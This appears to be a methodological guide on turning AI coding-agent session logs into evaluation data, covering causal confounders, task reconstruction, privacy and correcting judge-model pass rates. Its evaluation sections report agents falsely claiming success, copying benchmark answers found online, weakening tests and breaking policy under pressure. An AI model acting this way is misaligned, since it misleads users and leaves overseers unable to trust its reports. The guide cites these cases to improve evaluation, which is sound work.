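# Using Logged Agent Transcripts as Evaluation Data

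## What agent logs can and cannot be asked

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a search engine. The software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and any memory is its harness. Many harnesses record each session, so anyone who works with agents for a few months ends up with hundreds or thousands of records. People use these records to argue that a new model made the agent better, or that a longer instruction file made it worse. Some of these arguments are sound, but many fail because the log lacks tasks that would have changed the answer or because several things changed in the same month.

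In an ordinary session, a programmer opens Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, in a project folder and types "fix the failing tests". According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model might then run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. After each step the harness passes the result back to the model, which chooses the next step. The programmer can interrupt at any point. Throughout the session, the harness writes every message, tool call and result to a plain text file on the programmer's disk, and this file is the transcript.

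A task, such as fixing failing tests, does not always match one session. A programmer may ask for a new feature in the same session, or give up and try again the next morning in a new one. Analysts therefore work best from task records, with one row per task. Each row is built from one or more transcripts and includes the outcome and the settings in force. Analysts have to judge the outcome themselves, because logged tasks don't come with success criteria. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, includes such criteria in its definition of a task, which is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A logged request to "fix the failing tests" doesn't specify whether deleting a failing test would count.

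A success rate also reflects both the model and the harness. In an example from the same guide, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research results. The same model scored 95% after researchers fixed the grading and task descriptions and switched to a less restrictive harness.

### Why people turn to logs

Agents produce logs as they run, so collecting them takes no extra work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, turned to transcripts in early 2026. Its usual method, timing developers with and without AI, had become expensive because developers now lose too much by working without AI. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that reading logs yields information that pass-or-fail scores cannot, at far lower cost than running more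 evaluations. For example, only the transcript can show whether an agent fixed a bug by understanding it or by copying the patch from the project's history.

Logs also contain real work, which differs from benchmark work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. The most common specific request was to understand existing code (18.2% of prompts), ahead of writing new code (12.1%). Coding benchmarks, by contrast, mostly test whether an agent can produce a working patch.

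Tests can also saturate. Once an agent solves every solvable task in a test, the test can show decline but no further progress. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from public software projects, rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year. Logs don't saturate in this way, because users bring new and often harder tasks as agents improve. But this also makes logs a poor measure of progress, since the success rate can stay flat while the agent gets much better if users hand over harder work each month.

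### Three questions

An analyst can use a log to ask how the agent did on the tasks people gave it, how it would do on all the tasks people have, or whether one particular change caused a difference in its results. Each question requires different assumptions, even when the data are the same. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) similarly distinguishes between describing data, predicting from it, and working out what would have happened if the world had been different.

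Describing performance on the logged tasks requires a complete log and a sound way of scoring, but no causal theory. In *SWE-chat*, a judge model (a language model that scores transcripts) rated each session's success from 0 to 100, with a mean of 73.2. Such a description still has gaps. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions but could count a failure only where the developer objected to it in the conversation. It missed failures where the developer silently discarded the output or fixed the code by hand.

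A claim about performance on all tasks also depends on the sessions missing from the log. The tool behind *SWE-chat* stores a session only when the developer commits the work (saves it to the project's permanent history), so sessions that developers abandon in disgust tend to go unrecorded. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much this could lower their average score of 73.2. If a share *a* of all sessions went unrecorded and deserved a score of zero, the true mean would be (1 − *a*) × 73.2, which is 65.9 if 10% are missing, 58.6 at 20% and 51.2 at 30%. Nobody knows the real share, and it can't be determined from the log.

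This is selection bias, the error that arises when the tasks in the log differ systematically from the tasks the claim is about. Better collection removes some of it. *AgentLogs* (2026) draws on a cloud service on the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone can view every session on a public project, so the sample does not depend on developers choosing to share. But no collection method can capture tasks that people never delegated. METR considers this the most significant limit of transcripts, because people mostly use AI where they expect it to succeed.

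Most people have a causal question in mind, which is how an intervention, such as a new model, instruction file or tool, changed outcomes. The usual approach is a before-and-after comparison of outcomes, but the analyst wants to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same tasks without the intervention. If Y₁ is a task's outcome with the intervention and Y₀ is its outcome without it, each 1 for success and 0 for failure, then the effect on that task is Y₁ − Y₀. The average effect is the mean of this difference over all the tasks in question.

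Each logged task happened once, so the log doesn't show what would have happened under a different setup. *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook (Hernán and Robins, 2020), illustrates this problem with heart patients. A patient either receives a transplant or does not, so one of the two outcomes is never observed. With agents, unlike patients, an analyst can sometimes replay the task by running it again from its original starting state under a different setup. But a replay gives only an estimate of the missing outcome, because the user's corrections in the transcript were reactions to the original run, and agents' results vary between runs anyway.

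Without replays or an experiment, the analyst has to worry about confounders, which are things that change along with the intervention and also affect the outcome. Hernán and colleagues give the example of smoking in pregnancy. Women who smoke also differ from women who do not in diet, alcohol use and prenatal care, all of which affect whether the infant survives. For an agent, the confounder might be a model update that arrives in the same week as a new instruction file.

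Adjusting for everything in an agent log can bias a comparison between models, because the choice of model affects some of the logged variables. The same problem arises in studies of smoking and infant death. Birthweight is strongly associated with both, but smoking itself lowers birthweight, and adjusting for it makes smoking look protective among small babies. Session length can cause the same problem in an agent log. If a new model needs fewer turns for any given task, a twenty-turn session with it probably involves a harder task than a twenty-turn session with the old model, so comparing sessions of equal length will make the new model look worse than it is.

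An analyst cannot tell from the data alone that session length is the wrong variable to adjust for. The analyst also has to know how the system works, what else changed, and when. Accurate predictions don't replace this knowledge. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that high predictive accuracy "does not identify a causal effect". For example, a program might learn from a log that sessions with many user corrections usually fail, but it would be wrong to conclude that users should stop correcting the agent.

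### Accounting for an observed change

A useful discipline is to write the observed change as a sum:

observed change = effect of the intervention + effect of other changes in models, tools and users + change in task mix + change in measurement + chance

Task mix here means the shares of easy and hard tasks, or of kinds of task, in a period. Suppose a team gives its agent a new instruction file and the success rate climbs from 60% to 72%. The team will be inclined to credit the file with 12 points. An observer who could see everything might divide them like this (the numbers are invented):

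| Part | What happened | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The new instruction file | +3 |
| Other changes | The provider updated the model, and users learned to write fuller requests | +4 |
| Task mix | Easy tasks, which succeed 30 points more often than hard ones, went from 50% to 60% of the log | +3 |
| Measurement | A new judge model passed sessions that the old one would have failed | +3 |
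| Chance | Slightly unlucky draw of tasks and runs | −1 |
| Observed change | From 60% to 72% | +12 |

Without the file, the later tasks in this example would have succeeded 69% of the time, which is the counterfactual rate. The before-and-after comparison uses 60% instead, because that is the figure the team has. The log records the total gain of 12 percentage points, but nothing in it separates the 3 points due to the file from the other 9.

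Chance accounted for only one point here, but it could easily have accounted for more. With 400 independent tasks in each period, the standard error of the difference between 60% and 72% is about 3.3 points, so luck alone could easily produce a swing as large as the whole effect of the file. The parts of a change can also cancel each other out. If the tasks had become harder over the same months, the team might have seen no change and dropped a file that was helping.

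The effects of real changes seldom add up so neatly. Suppose the file tells the agent to run the tests before it finishes, and one of the other changes is a tool that makes tests run quickly. The file alone might add 2 points and the other changes alone 3, while together they add 7. The extra 2 points come from the combination, and splitting them evenly to get 3 and 4, as in the table, is only a convention. The file's effect may also depend on the tasks. If it adds 1 point on easy tasks and 5 on hard ones, it adds 3 points on average when half the log is easy tasks and 2.6 when 60% is. The sum is most useful as a checklist. An analyst who credits the whole change to the intervention is assuming that every other item on the list had no effect, and should be ready to defend that assumption for each item.

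Between the April and September 2026 releases of *SWE-chat*, the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. This 15.1-point rise is not enough to show that agents improved, because the sample and developers' habits also changed. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. "Vibe coding", in which the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code, rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Developers keep more of the agent's code when they work that way (65.0%, against 55.9% when they write some of the code themselves). Baumann and colleagues do not treat that gap as causal, since it may reflect better output or less scrutiny.

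If the rate within each way of working is held fixed, the move towards vibe coding explains at most 3.5 of the 15.1 points, because the share kept in the September sample would have been 55.9% instead of 59.4% without any vibe coding. The remaining 11.6 points or more could come from better models, different projects, different agents or laxer review, and the two totals are not enough to tell which.

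### An older list of threats

Campbell and Stanley (1963) applied this way of thinking to classrooms in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. A researcher would test a group of pupils, try a new teaching method and test them again. They thought this design worth using when nothing better was possible, but they presented it as a "bad example" and listed the rival explanations for any change in the scores. They also separated internal validity (whether the treatment made a difference in the study) from external validity (whether it would do so elsewhere), a distinction that Kirgis and colleagues now apply to agent benchmarks. Five of Campbell and Stanley's threats to internal validity carry over directly.

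| Threat | In a classroom | In an agent log | Part of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | France falls while students are reading Nazi propaganda for a study of attitudes | The provider updates the model in the same week | Other changes |
| Maturation | Pupils grow older, or more tired | Users get better at writing requests | Other changes |
| Instrumentation | Graders' standards shift between tests | A new judge model scores the later sessions | Measurement |
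| Regression | Pupils picked for very low scores do better next time regardless | A team rewrites its instructions after an unusually bad week | Chance |
| Selection | The groups under comparison contain different kinds of pupils | Users give the new model harder tasks | Task mix |

Selection is the threat that changes most between classrooms and logs. Campbell and Stanley treat the before-and-after design as safe from it because the same pupils sit both tests. They see it as a threat when a researcher compares a group that received the treatment with another that did not. In a log, the tasks from May are different from the tasks from March, and the people who chose them knew which model they were using. A before-and-after comparison of logged tasks therefore has the weaknesses of both designs.

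## Building a record of tasks from session files

To check for these threats, an analyst needs task records, but session files aren't divided by task. A file may hold ten tasks or only part of one, along with a lot of text that no person typed. The rules for turning files into task records can change a success rate by many percentage points, so the analyst should write them down and apply them identically to every period.

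### What a session file holds

Claude Code stores each session as one file, in a folder named after the project. The file is in JSONL format, in which each line is a separate structured record. According to Anthropic, a line can hold a message, a tool call or its result, a record of a request to the model, or metadata. *Claude Code Transcript Format*, an unofficial description, lists the accompanying fields, which include the record's type and identifier, the identifier of the preceding message, the session identifier, a timestamp, the harness version and the git branch (the line of development the programmer was working on). Records of the model's replies also give the model's name and the number of tokens used.

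Anthropic treats this format as internal and warns that any release can break a script that reads it. wal.sh's *REPL-Driven Schema Archaeology*, a research note on 7,909 session files from 38 versions of Claude Code, found that a strict template inferred from the newest version rejected every sampled record from the oldest ones. Blocks of model reasoning appeared in version 2.1.19, vanished, and became standard from version 2.1.138. An analyst who counted these blocks would have found a sudden rise in reasoning that came entirely from the file format. A parser should therefore accept the fields of every version in the log and report how many lines it could not read.

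The first step is to copy the files somewhere safe, because Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. An analyst who starts in mid-March may find nothing from January. Users can change the period, and Willison (2025), a programmer with 379 MB of logs, recommends setting it to 99,999 days. Recent versions keep transcripts from the Claude desktop app indefinitely unless someone sets a limit. If nobody has changed these settings, the logs can therefore contain old desktop sessions but no old terminal sessions, which biases the sample. A hook, a script that the harness runs at a set moment, can archive each transcript when its session ends.

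### Session, request or task

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) divides each session into user requests, and each request into steps. A step is one model call plus any tool calls it produces. Across 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, the median session had one request, but the mean was 9.2 and the longest 1% had 137 or more. A long session is a poor unit for measuring success because it may contain twenty finished tasks and one failure. A single request is often too small, since "no, the other file" is a request but continues the same task.

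Studies also define "session" differently. *AgentLogs* contains 363,624 tasks and 635,886 sessions, or about 1.7 per task, but its sessions are single executions of the agent. Most other studies would call each of these a turn or a prompt, so a success rate "per session" in *AgentLogs* would not be comparable with one in *SWE-chat*.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent on Monday to fix a bug in how her program handles dates. The agent fails, and she closes the session. On Tuesday she opens a new session and describes the bug more fully, and the agent fixes it. The agent succeeded in one of two sessions (50%) but completed the only task (100%). The session rate measures how often an attempt works, while the task rate measures how often she ends up with what she wanted.

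The choice can also reverse a comparison. In the invented example below, people bring 100 tasks in each of two periods, and the agent succeeds on 60% of first attempts and 50% of second attempts in both. The only difference is that people retry 10 of their 40 failures in the first period and all 40 in the second.

| Measure | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts that succeed | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
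| Sessions that succeed | 65 of 110 (59%) | 80 of 140 (57%) |
| Tasks that succeed in the end | 65 of 100 (65%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The rate per task rises by 15 points and the rate per session falls by 2, although the agent has not changed. The task is the best unit for most purposes, provided each row also gives the number of attempts and the outcome of the first. The analyst can then calculate all three rates and see whether persistence explains a change.

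Commits mark finished work, but they are an unreliable alternative because a session can span several commits and a commit can draw on several sessions. Baumann and colleagues could match sessions to committed lines unambiguously in only 47.7% of cases. An analyst who keeps only the clean matches discards about half the log, probably including more of the long and tangled work.

### From lines to tasks

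Before grouping lines into tasks, the analyst must remove copies. One reply from the model often takes up several lines. The average is 2.09 according to Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Glossary*, which documents how an open-source monitoring project reads these files. Counting lines as replies would roughly double the total, so the analyst should group lines by their shared message identifier. Branching a session, which lets a user try a second approach, copies the whole conversation so far into a new file with a new session identifier. Repetition can also come from compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. To handle this, *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of agents that optimise low-level code, counts each tool call once, by its identifier, across the main transcript and any summaries. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* combines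 two collections of sessions and confirms, by comparing repository names, that no project appears in both.

Repeated tasks, unlike copied records, should stay. A request for the same sales report every morning counts as thirty tasks a month. Microsoft's *Convert agent traces into evaluation datasets (preview)* describes a service that reduces the number of near-identical prompts when it builds a test set from logs. This lowers the cost of testing, but the success rate on the reduced set is no longer the rate users experienced.

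The next step is to find the messages a person typed. In a Claude Code file, the type "user" also covers tool results, compaction summaries and notices that a background job has finished. The average session in *TraceLab* had 9.2 requests and 101.4 tool calls, so counting every tool result as a human message would inflate the total about twelvefold. Claude Code marks most human input in a field for the message's origin, which is a better guide than the type. A parser can miss messages that a person sends while the agent is working, because they arrive with the next tool result. Many of these are likely to be corrections, so leaving them out will make the agent look better than it was.

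Baumann and colleagues removed interruption markers and text the harness had injected before sorting prompts by topic. An analyst who wants to judge outcomes should record the interruptions in a separate column before removing the markers, since people often stop an agent because it is going wrong.

Some sessions don't begin with a request for work. Between 24 November and 8 December 2025, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions in *AgentLogs* were requests for a code review, which are rare in the rest of the data. GitHub probably recorded reviews as agent sessions for a short time. A column for what triggered each session lets the analyst separate these from ordinary tasks.

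Agents can also hand part of a task to other agents, called subagents. This happened at least once in 48% of the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat*. Claude Code writes each subagent's work to a separate file and puts the subagent's identifier in the parent's record of the launch. The analyst should use this identifier to attach the subagent's tool calls and tokens to the parent's task. Otherwise the subagent's file will look like a session without a human participant, and the task will appear to have used fewer tool calls and tokens than it did. A subagent that runs in the background also produces an immediate acknowledgement in the parent's file, which a parser could wrongly record as the subagent's result.

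The last step, joining attempts at the same task, needs the most judgement. A resumed session normally keeps its identifier and continues in the same file. But if the programmer clears the conversation or opens a new session, the identifier changes, and no field marks the new session as a retry. A workable rule is to join two attempts if they concern the same project, pursue the same goal and are no more than seven days apart. The analyst can use branch names, issue numbers and edited files to find likely pairs. A person or a judge model then confirms each pair, ideally without knowing which period it comes from. The analyst should also follow every task for the same number of days. Otherwise tasks from the last week of the log will seem to fail more often, because people have not yet had time to retry them.

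### Settings to record at the time

Each row needs the settings in force when the work began. Some are in the transcript and are lost when the harness deletes it, while others are never recorded there. A short script can save them at the start of each session. For the instruction file, the script can store a copy or a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents change.

| Setting | Example | How it gets lost |
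|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | claude-opus-4-8 | Cursor, another coding tool, leaves it out of the exports in *Ask, Don't Equip*, and *AgentLogs* lacks it for 25.3% of sessions |
| Harness version | 2.1.310 | Claude Code writes it in the transcript and later deletes the transcript |
| Reasoning setting | high | Claude Code's monitoring data includes it, but only if someone has switched monitoring on |
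| Instruction-file version | a hash of the file | People overwrite the file, and personal instruction files sit outside the project's history |
| Repository commit | a3f91c2, with two files changed since | The transcript names the branch, which moves on as people commit new work |
| Parallel sessions | 3 | Claude Code removes its record of each running session when that session exits |

The commit and any uncommitted changes matter most for replay, because nobody can restore the starting state without them. An analyst can partly reconstruct the number of parallel sessions from timestamps, but only if every overlapping transcript survives and the person used no other agent. Later estimates of time saved need this number because they can count the same hour of a person's day more than once when sessions overlap.

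Settings can change in the middle of a task. The programmer with the date bug, for example, might have switched to a new instruction file between Monday and Tuesday. Crediting Tuesday's success to the new file would overstate its effect, because the second attempt also had a fuller description of the bug. It is safer to assign the task to the settings of its first attempt, mark the row as mixed, and check whether the conclusion changes without the mixed rows. Even a single session can be mixed, because Claude Code does not restore every launch option when a user resumes a session.

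The analysis needs the same careful record-keeping. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study based on *SWE-chat*, every result file records the code commit, configuration hash, random seed and model snapshot that produced it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that the log also include the grader's input, scoring rules and decision.

### Gaps inside a surviving file

A complete file still doesn't show exactly what the agent saw. After a compaction, the older messages remain in Claude Code's file, but the model works from a summary of them. Zhu and colleagues detected compactions from sudden drops in the amount of text sent to the model, and found at least one in 9.7% of sessions (18.4% for OpenAI's Codex and 4.5% for Claude Code). If an agent fails to follow an instruction from early in a long session, the analyst should check whether the summary included the instruction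 before calling the failure disobedience.

The model's reasoning is often missing too. Both Claude Code and Codex encrypted it in the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected. Codex reported how many tokens the reasoning took, while Claude Code only counted them in the total output. When the reasoning is hidden, an evaluator can see from the transcript that an agent deleted a test, but has to infer why from the agent's actions and what it told the user.

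A session file doesn't record work done in other tools unless the agent reads the result. A programmer may rewrite the agent's code in an editor, or paste the problem into a different chatbot and solve it there. Baumann and colleagues found that developers deleted 29.8% of agent-written code before committing, but they needed both the transcripts and the committed files to measure this. Each row should therefore link to the final state of the work where one exists.

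### Standards for agent traces

Teams that use several agents face a different file format for each. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, is developing shared names for agent records. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, and spans can be nested. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one kind of span for running an agent and another for executing a tool. The fields include a conversation identifier, the agent's version and token counts. Separate fields record the model requested and the model that answered, which helps when a general name such as "gpt-4" points to different snapshots over time. The conversation identifier covers a session or thread, so the analyst still has to work out which records belong to each task.

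These conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Field names have also changed. For example, Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that version 1.37 replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A query that uses only the new name will silently drop older rows, so each row should include the convention's version.

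Claude Code can export monitoring data through OpenTelemetry, and some of it fills gaps in the transcript. According to Anthropic's reference, the data includes whether a session was fresh or resumed, which agent launched a subagent, and how long each tool call took and whether it succeeded. But the export hides prompt text by default, and its "user prompt" event also fires on turns that Claude Code starts by itself. A team that wants to judge outcomes from the export alone has to turn on text collection beforehand.

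### Privacy before sharing

Claude Code stores transcripts as unencrypted text. If the agent opens a file of passwords or a command prints an access key, those secrets end up in the transcript. Anthropic suggests keeping transcripts for a shorter time as one protection, but this conflicts with the analyst's wish to keep everything. A reasonable compromise is to move transcripts promptly into an archive that few people can open and let the harness delete the originals.

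Before sharing anything, the analyst should search the transcripts for credentials, remove any found, and have their owners cancel them. Names need replacing in messages, folder paths, branch names and tool output, which may include customers' data. Zhu and colleagues replaced user, project and session identifiers with stable pseudonyms, so that readers could still follow one person's sessions over time. They also removed all the text of messages and tool results, and published only its length, along with timestamps and token counts.

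Such a release supports research on cost and speed, but nobody can use it to check whether a task succeeded. The analyst should therefore score the tasks before stripping the text and keep the originals in the restricted archive for rescoring. Sending transcripts to an outside company's judge model is also sharing, so the analyst has to remove credentials and names first.

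## Deciding whether each task succeeded

Logged tasks come without success criteria, so the analyst has to infer each outcome from evidence such as a passing test suite, a merged change or a user's thanks. Each kind of evidence is missing from some successful tasks and present in some failed ones.

| Measure | Failures it can count as successes | Successes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | The agent weakened a test or wrote code that nobody can maintain | The agent used a valid method that the tests did not allow for |
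| Change merged and still in place weeks later | Nobody reviewed the change, or the bug has not surfaced yet | The user only wanted an explanation, or the team dropped the feature |
| User approves or corrects | The user approved without checking | The user corrected details of work that ended well |
| User leaves in silence | The user gave up, or believed a false claim | None, if silence always counts as success |
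| Judge model passes it | The agent's closing message sounded confident | The proof of success lies outside the transcript |

### Tests, merges and users' reactions

Tests give the most objective evidence, but they cover only what somebody thought to check. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which project maintainers would have declined to merge about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests, often because the code was hard to read or broke project standards. Tests can also fail good work. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited the test scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and found no false passes, but its two annotators found 37 and 35 successes among the runs that the scripts had failed. In one of these runs, the agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted "Huashan Mountain.jpg". In real work, the agent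 may also write or edit the tests, so the analyst should check the transcript for changes to them before counting a pass.

A merged change has at least satisfied whoever merged it, and one that survives four weeks has probably been of some use. How strongly this indicates success depends on how closely people check the code. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the commits in their collection and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent had written nearly all the code, against 0.12 where people had written all of it. A measure based on commits would count the changes that introduced these vulnerabilities as successes.

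Corrections alone are a poor sign of failure. Claude Code users in the same collection interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, yet the judge model rated 87.5% of all sessions at 50 or more out of 100. Checking whether the agent resolved the last complaint is more useful. Whether users express approval depends partly on their manners. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found slightly more verified successes among managers than among software engineers, possibly because managers are more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

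In the same study, the success rate depended heavily on the definition. A judge model decided whether each person had succeeded, and "verified success" also required a hard signal, such as a matching commit, passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions by people rated as novices were at least partly successful 77% of the time but reached verified success only 15% of the time. For people rated intermediate or above, the figures were 91–92% and 28–33%. The strict measure misses useful explanations that produce no commit, while the loose one includes half-finished work. An analyst who reports a single success rate should therefore state which definition it uses.

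### Why silence looks like success

A transcript can show no sign of failure even when the task failed. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for a refund, and the agent replies that the money is on its way, although it never issued the refund. The customer leaves satisfied and only complains two weeks later, by telephone, so the transcript contains a confident claim of success and no objection. A customer who gives up in frustration and closes the window also leaves no objection in the transcript.

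*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls the first case "false success" and measures how common it is by comparing agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In the airline and retail tasks, agents falsely claimed success in 45–48% of the conversations that failed. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%, but a single domain is not enough to show that the checking caused the difference.

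Judge models did badly at spotting false successes. Advani measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best of five judges scored 0.64, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on conversations with known outcomes, scored 0.83. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as proof of success, and giving them the full task specification did not help. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may do better, but an analyst would need to test that.

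Checking the result itself, by querying the database or running the program, is safer than relying on the user's reaction. If checking every task is impractical, the analyst can record tasks that got no reaction as a separate category and inspect a random sample of them. For example, if users approve 300 of 1,000 tasks, object to 200 and don't react to the other 500, counting silence as success gives a success rate of 80%. If the analyst inspects 50 of the silent tasks and finds that 14 failed, the estimate drops to 66%, even assuming that every approved task succeeded.

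### When a pass or fail score is wrong

A benchmark score can misrepresent what an agent did, even when the benchmark has a fixed answer key. Kirgis and colleagues define log analysis as the systematic tracking and analysis of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during an evaluation. They argue that no agent evaluation is credible without it, and collect cases in which the logs showed that the score was wrong.

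| Evaluation | Score | What the logs revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Web research questions | Pass | Agents found the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers |
| Cybersecurity challenges | Pass | Agents found published solutions containing the exact answers |
| Reproducing a scientific figure | Pass | An agent read text files instead of running the scripts |
| HCAST, METR's set of software tasks | Fail | A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% |
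| CORE-Bench | Fail | Overly strict numerical ranges understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17% |

Their own case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves a simulated customer while following a policy document. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed more often. After checking each task by hand, they found faults in 25 of the 50. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The benchmark's usual score is the share of tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five. Across 13 agents, the average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% once they excluded the faulty tasks. These figures imply an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

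Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in and broke the policy roughly four times as often when customers pressed for an exception.

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles, which also suit logs of everyday work:

1. Decide what the analysis is meant to establish, because that determines which errors matter. A search for deleted databases must not miss any, while an estimate of a success rate needs to limit errors in both directions.
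2. Check that the log contains everything the question requires, including the agent's full instructions.
3. Write explicit rules for labelling, and compare the labels with human ones on transcripts that played no part in refining the rules.
4. Count how often a behaviour occurs in successes and in failures before estimating its effect, and make no causal claim without an experiment or something close to one.

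Judge models that read long transcripts may reintroduce the errors that log analysis is meant to remove. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out the task, but Advani's results show that judges can still fail at a narrow question when the transcript is misleading. In the τ-Bench study, GPT-5 caught 92% of the faulty tasks, but a third of the tasks it flagged were sound. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other, and a separate manual review by a team at Amazon reached the same verdict on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

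### Testing a judge model before using it

Few people can read thousands of transcripts, so most large analyses rely on a judge model. The analyst should first write the criteria for success. For the task "fix the failing tests", the criteria might be that the tests that failed at the start now pass, the agent did not delete or weaken any test, and no other test has broken.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give advice from building a judge for agents that use web browsers. Criteria should be specific and should not overlap, or the judge will penalize the same mistake several times. They should be based on the task alone, because a model that writes and applies criteria in one step tends to fit them to what the agent did. The judge should also score the agent's conduct separately from the outcome, because an agent can do everything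 right and still fail to make a booking if the site requires a password it doesn't have. Two earlier judges passed at least 22% and at least 45% of failed runs, while the new one passed between 1% and 8%. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in agreement with people to better criteria.

Next, people label a random sample by hand. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 transcripts using the same information as the judge, without seeing its verdicts. This is a fair test of whether the judge reads the evidence as a person would. To learn whether tasks really succeeded, the labellers need more evidence than the judge had, such as the finished program, because otherwise they may believe the same false claims. *Skill Coverage* (2026) sets out a sensible order, in which people compare their labels with each other, then with the judge's, and only then freeze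 the judging prompt. Changing the judge or the criteria midway would make results from before and after the change incomparable.

Overall agreement is a poor summary of these comparisons. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelling agents' errors agreed on 86.8% of decisions, but their Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.47. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. Reliability also varies by question. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges agreed well with people on whether an agent had read forbidden files or damaged its environment, but were less reliable on whether it had followed its instructions throughout a long log.

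The analyst therefore needs the judge's error rate in each direction. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. Here is an invented sample of 200 tasks:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded | 138 | 7 | 145 |
| Really failed | 22 | 33 | 55 |

The judge agrees with the human labels on 171 of 200 tasks (85.5%), but it passes 40% of the failures. Its sensitivity is 138/145, or about 0.95, and its specificity is 33/55, or 0.60. These calculations assume the tasks are a random sample of the log. An analyst who picks equal numbers of passes and fails has to reweight them to match their shares of the log before calculating these rates.

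### Correcting the pass rate

Given both error rates, simple algebra can recover the true success rate. Let *θ* be the true rate. The judge passes real successes at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and real failures at a rate of 1 − specificity. Its observed pass rate is therefore:

observed = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Expanding the right-hand side and collecting the terms in *θ* gives:

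observed = *θ* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and it passes 80% of 1,000 logged tasks. The true success rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. As a check, if 727 tasks succeeded, the judge would pass about 691 of them and about 109 of the 273 failures, for a total of 800.

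The formula works only if the denominator is above zero, meaning the judge does better than chance. It can also produce impossible answers, such as a negative success rate here if the observed rate were 35%. That would be a sign that the error rates do not fit the log.

### How much uncertainty the correction adds

The analyst has only estimates of the judge's error rates, and a confidence interval has to reflect this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

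variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q₀*(1 − *q₀*)/*m₀* + *θ*² × *q₁*(1 − *q₁*)/*m₁*] / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed pass rate over *n* tasks, *q₁* is the sensitivity estimated from *m₁* real successes, and *q₀* is the specificity estimated from *m₀* real failures. The first term reflects the limited number of tasks in the log, and the other two reflect the limited number of hand labels. Dividing by the squared denominator magnifies all three, which multiplies the variance by 3.3 in the example.

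| Method, for the example above | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 80% | ±2.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, if the error rates were known exactly | 73% | ±4.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from 200 labels | 73% | ±9.1 points |
| The 200 hand labels alone | 73% | ±6.2 points |
| Hand labels combined with the judge (PPI++) | 73% | ±5.2 points |

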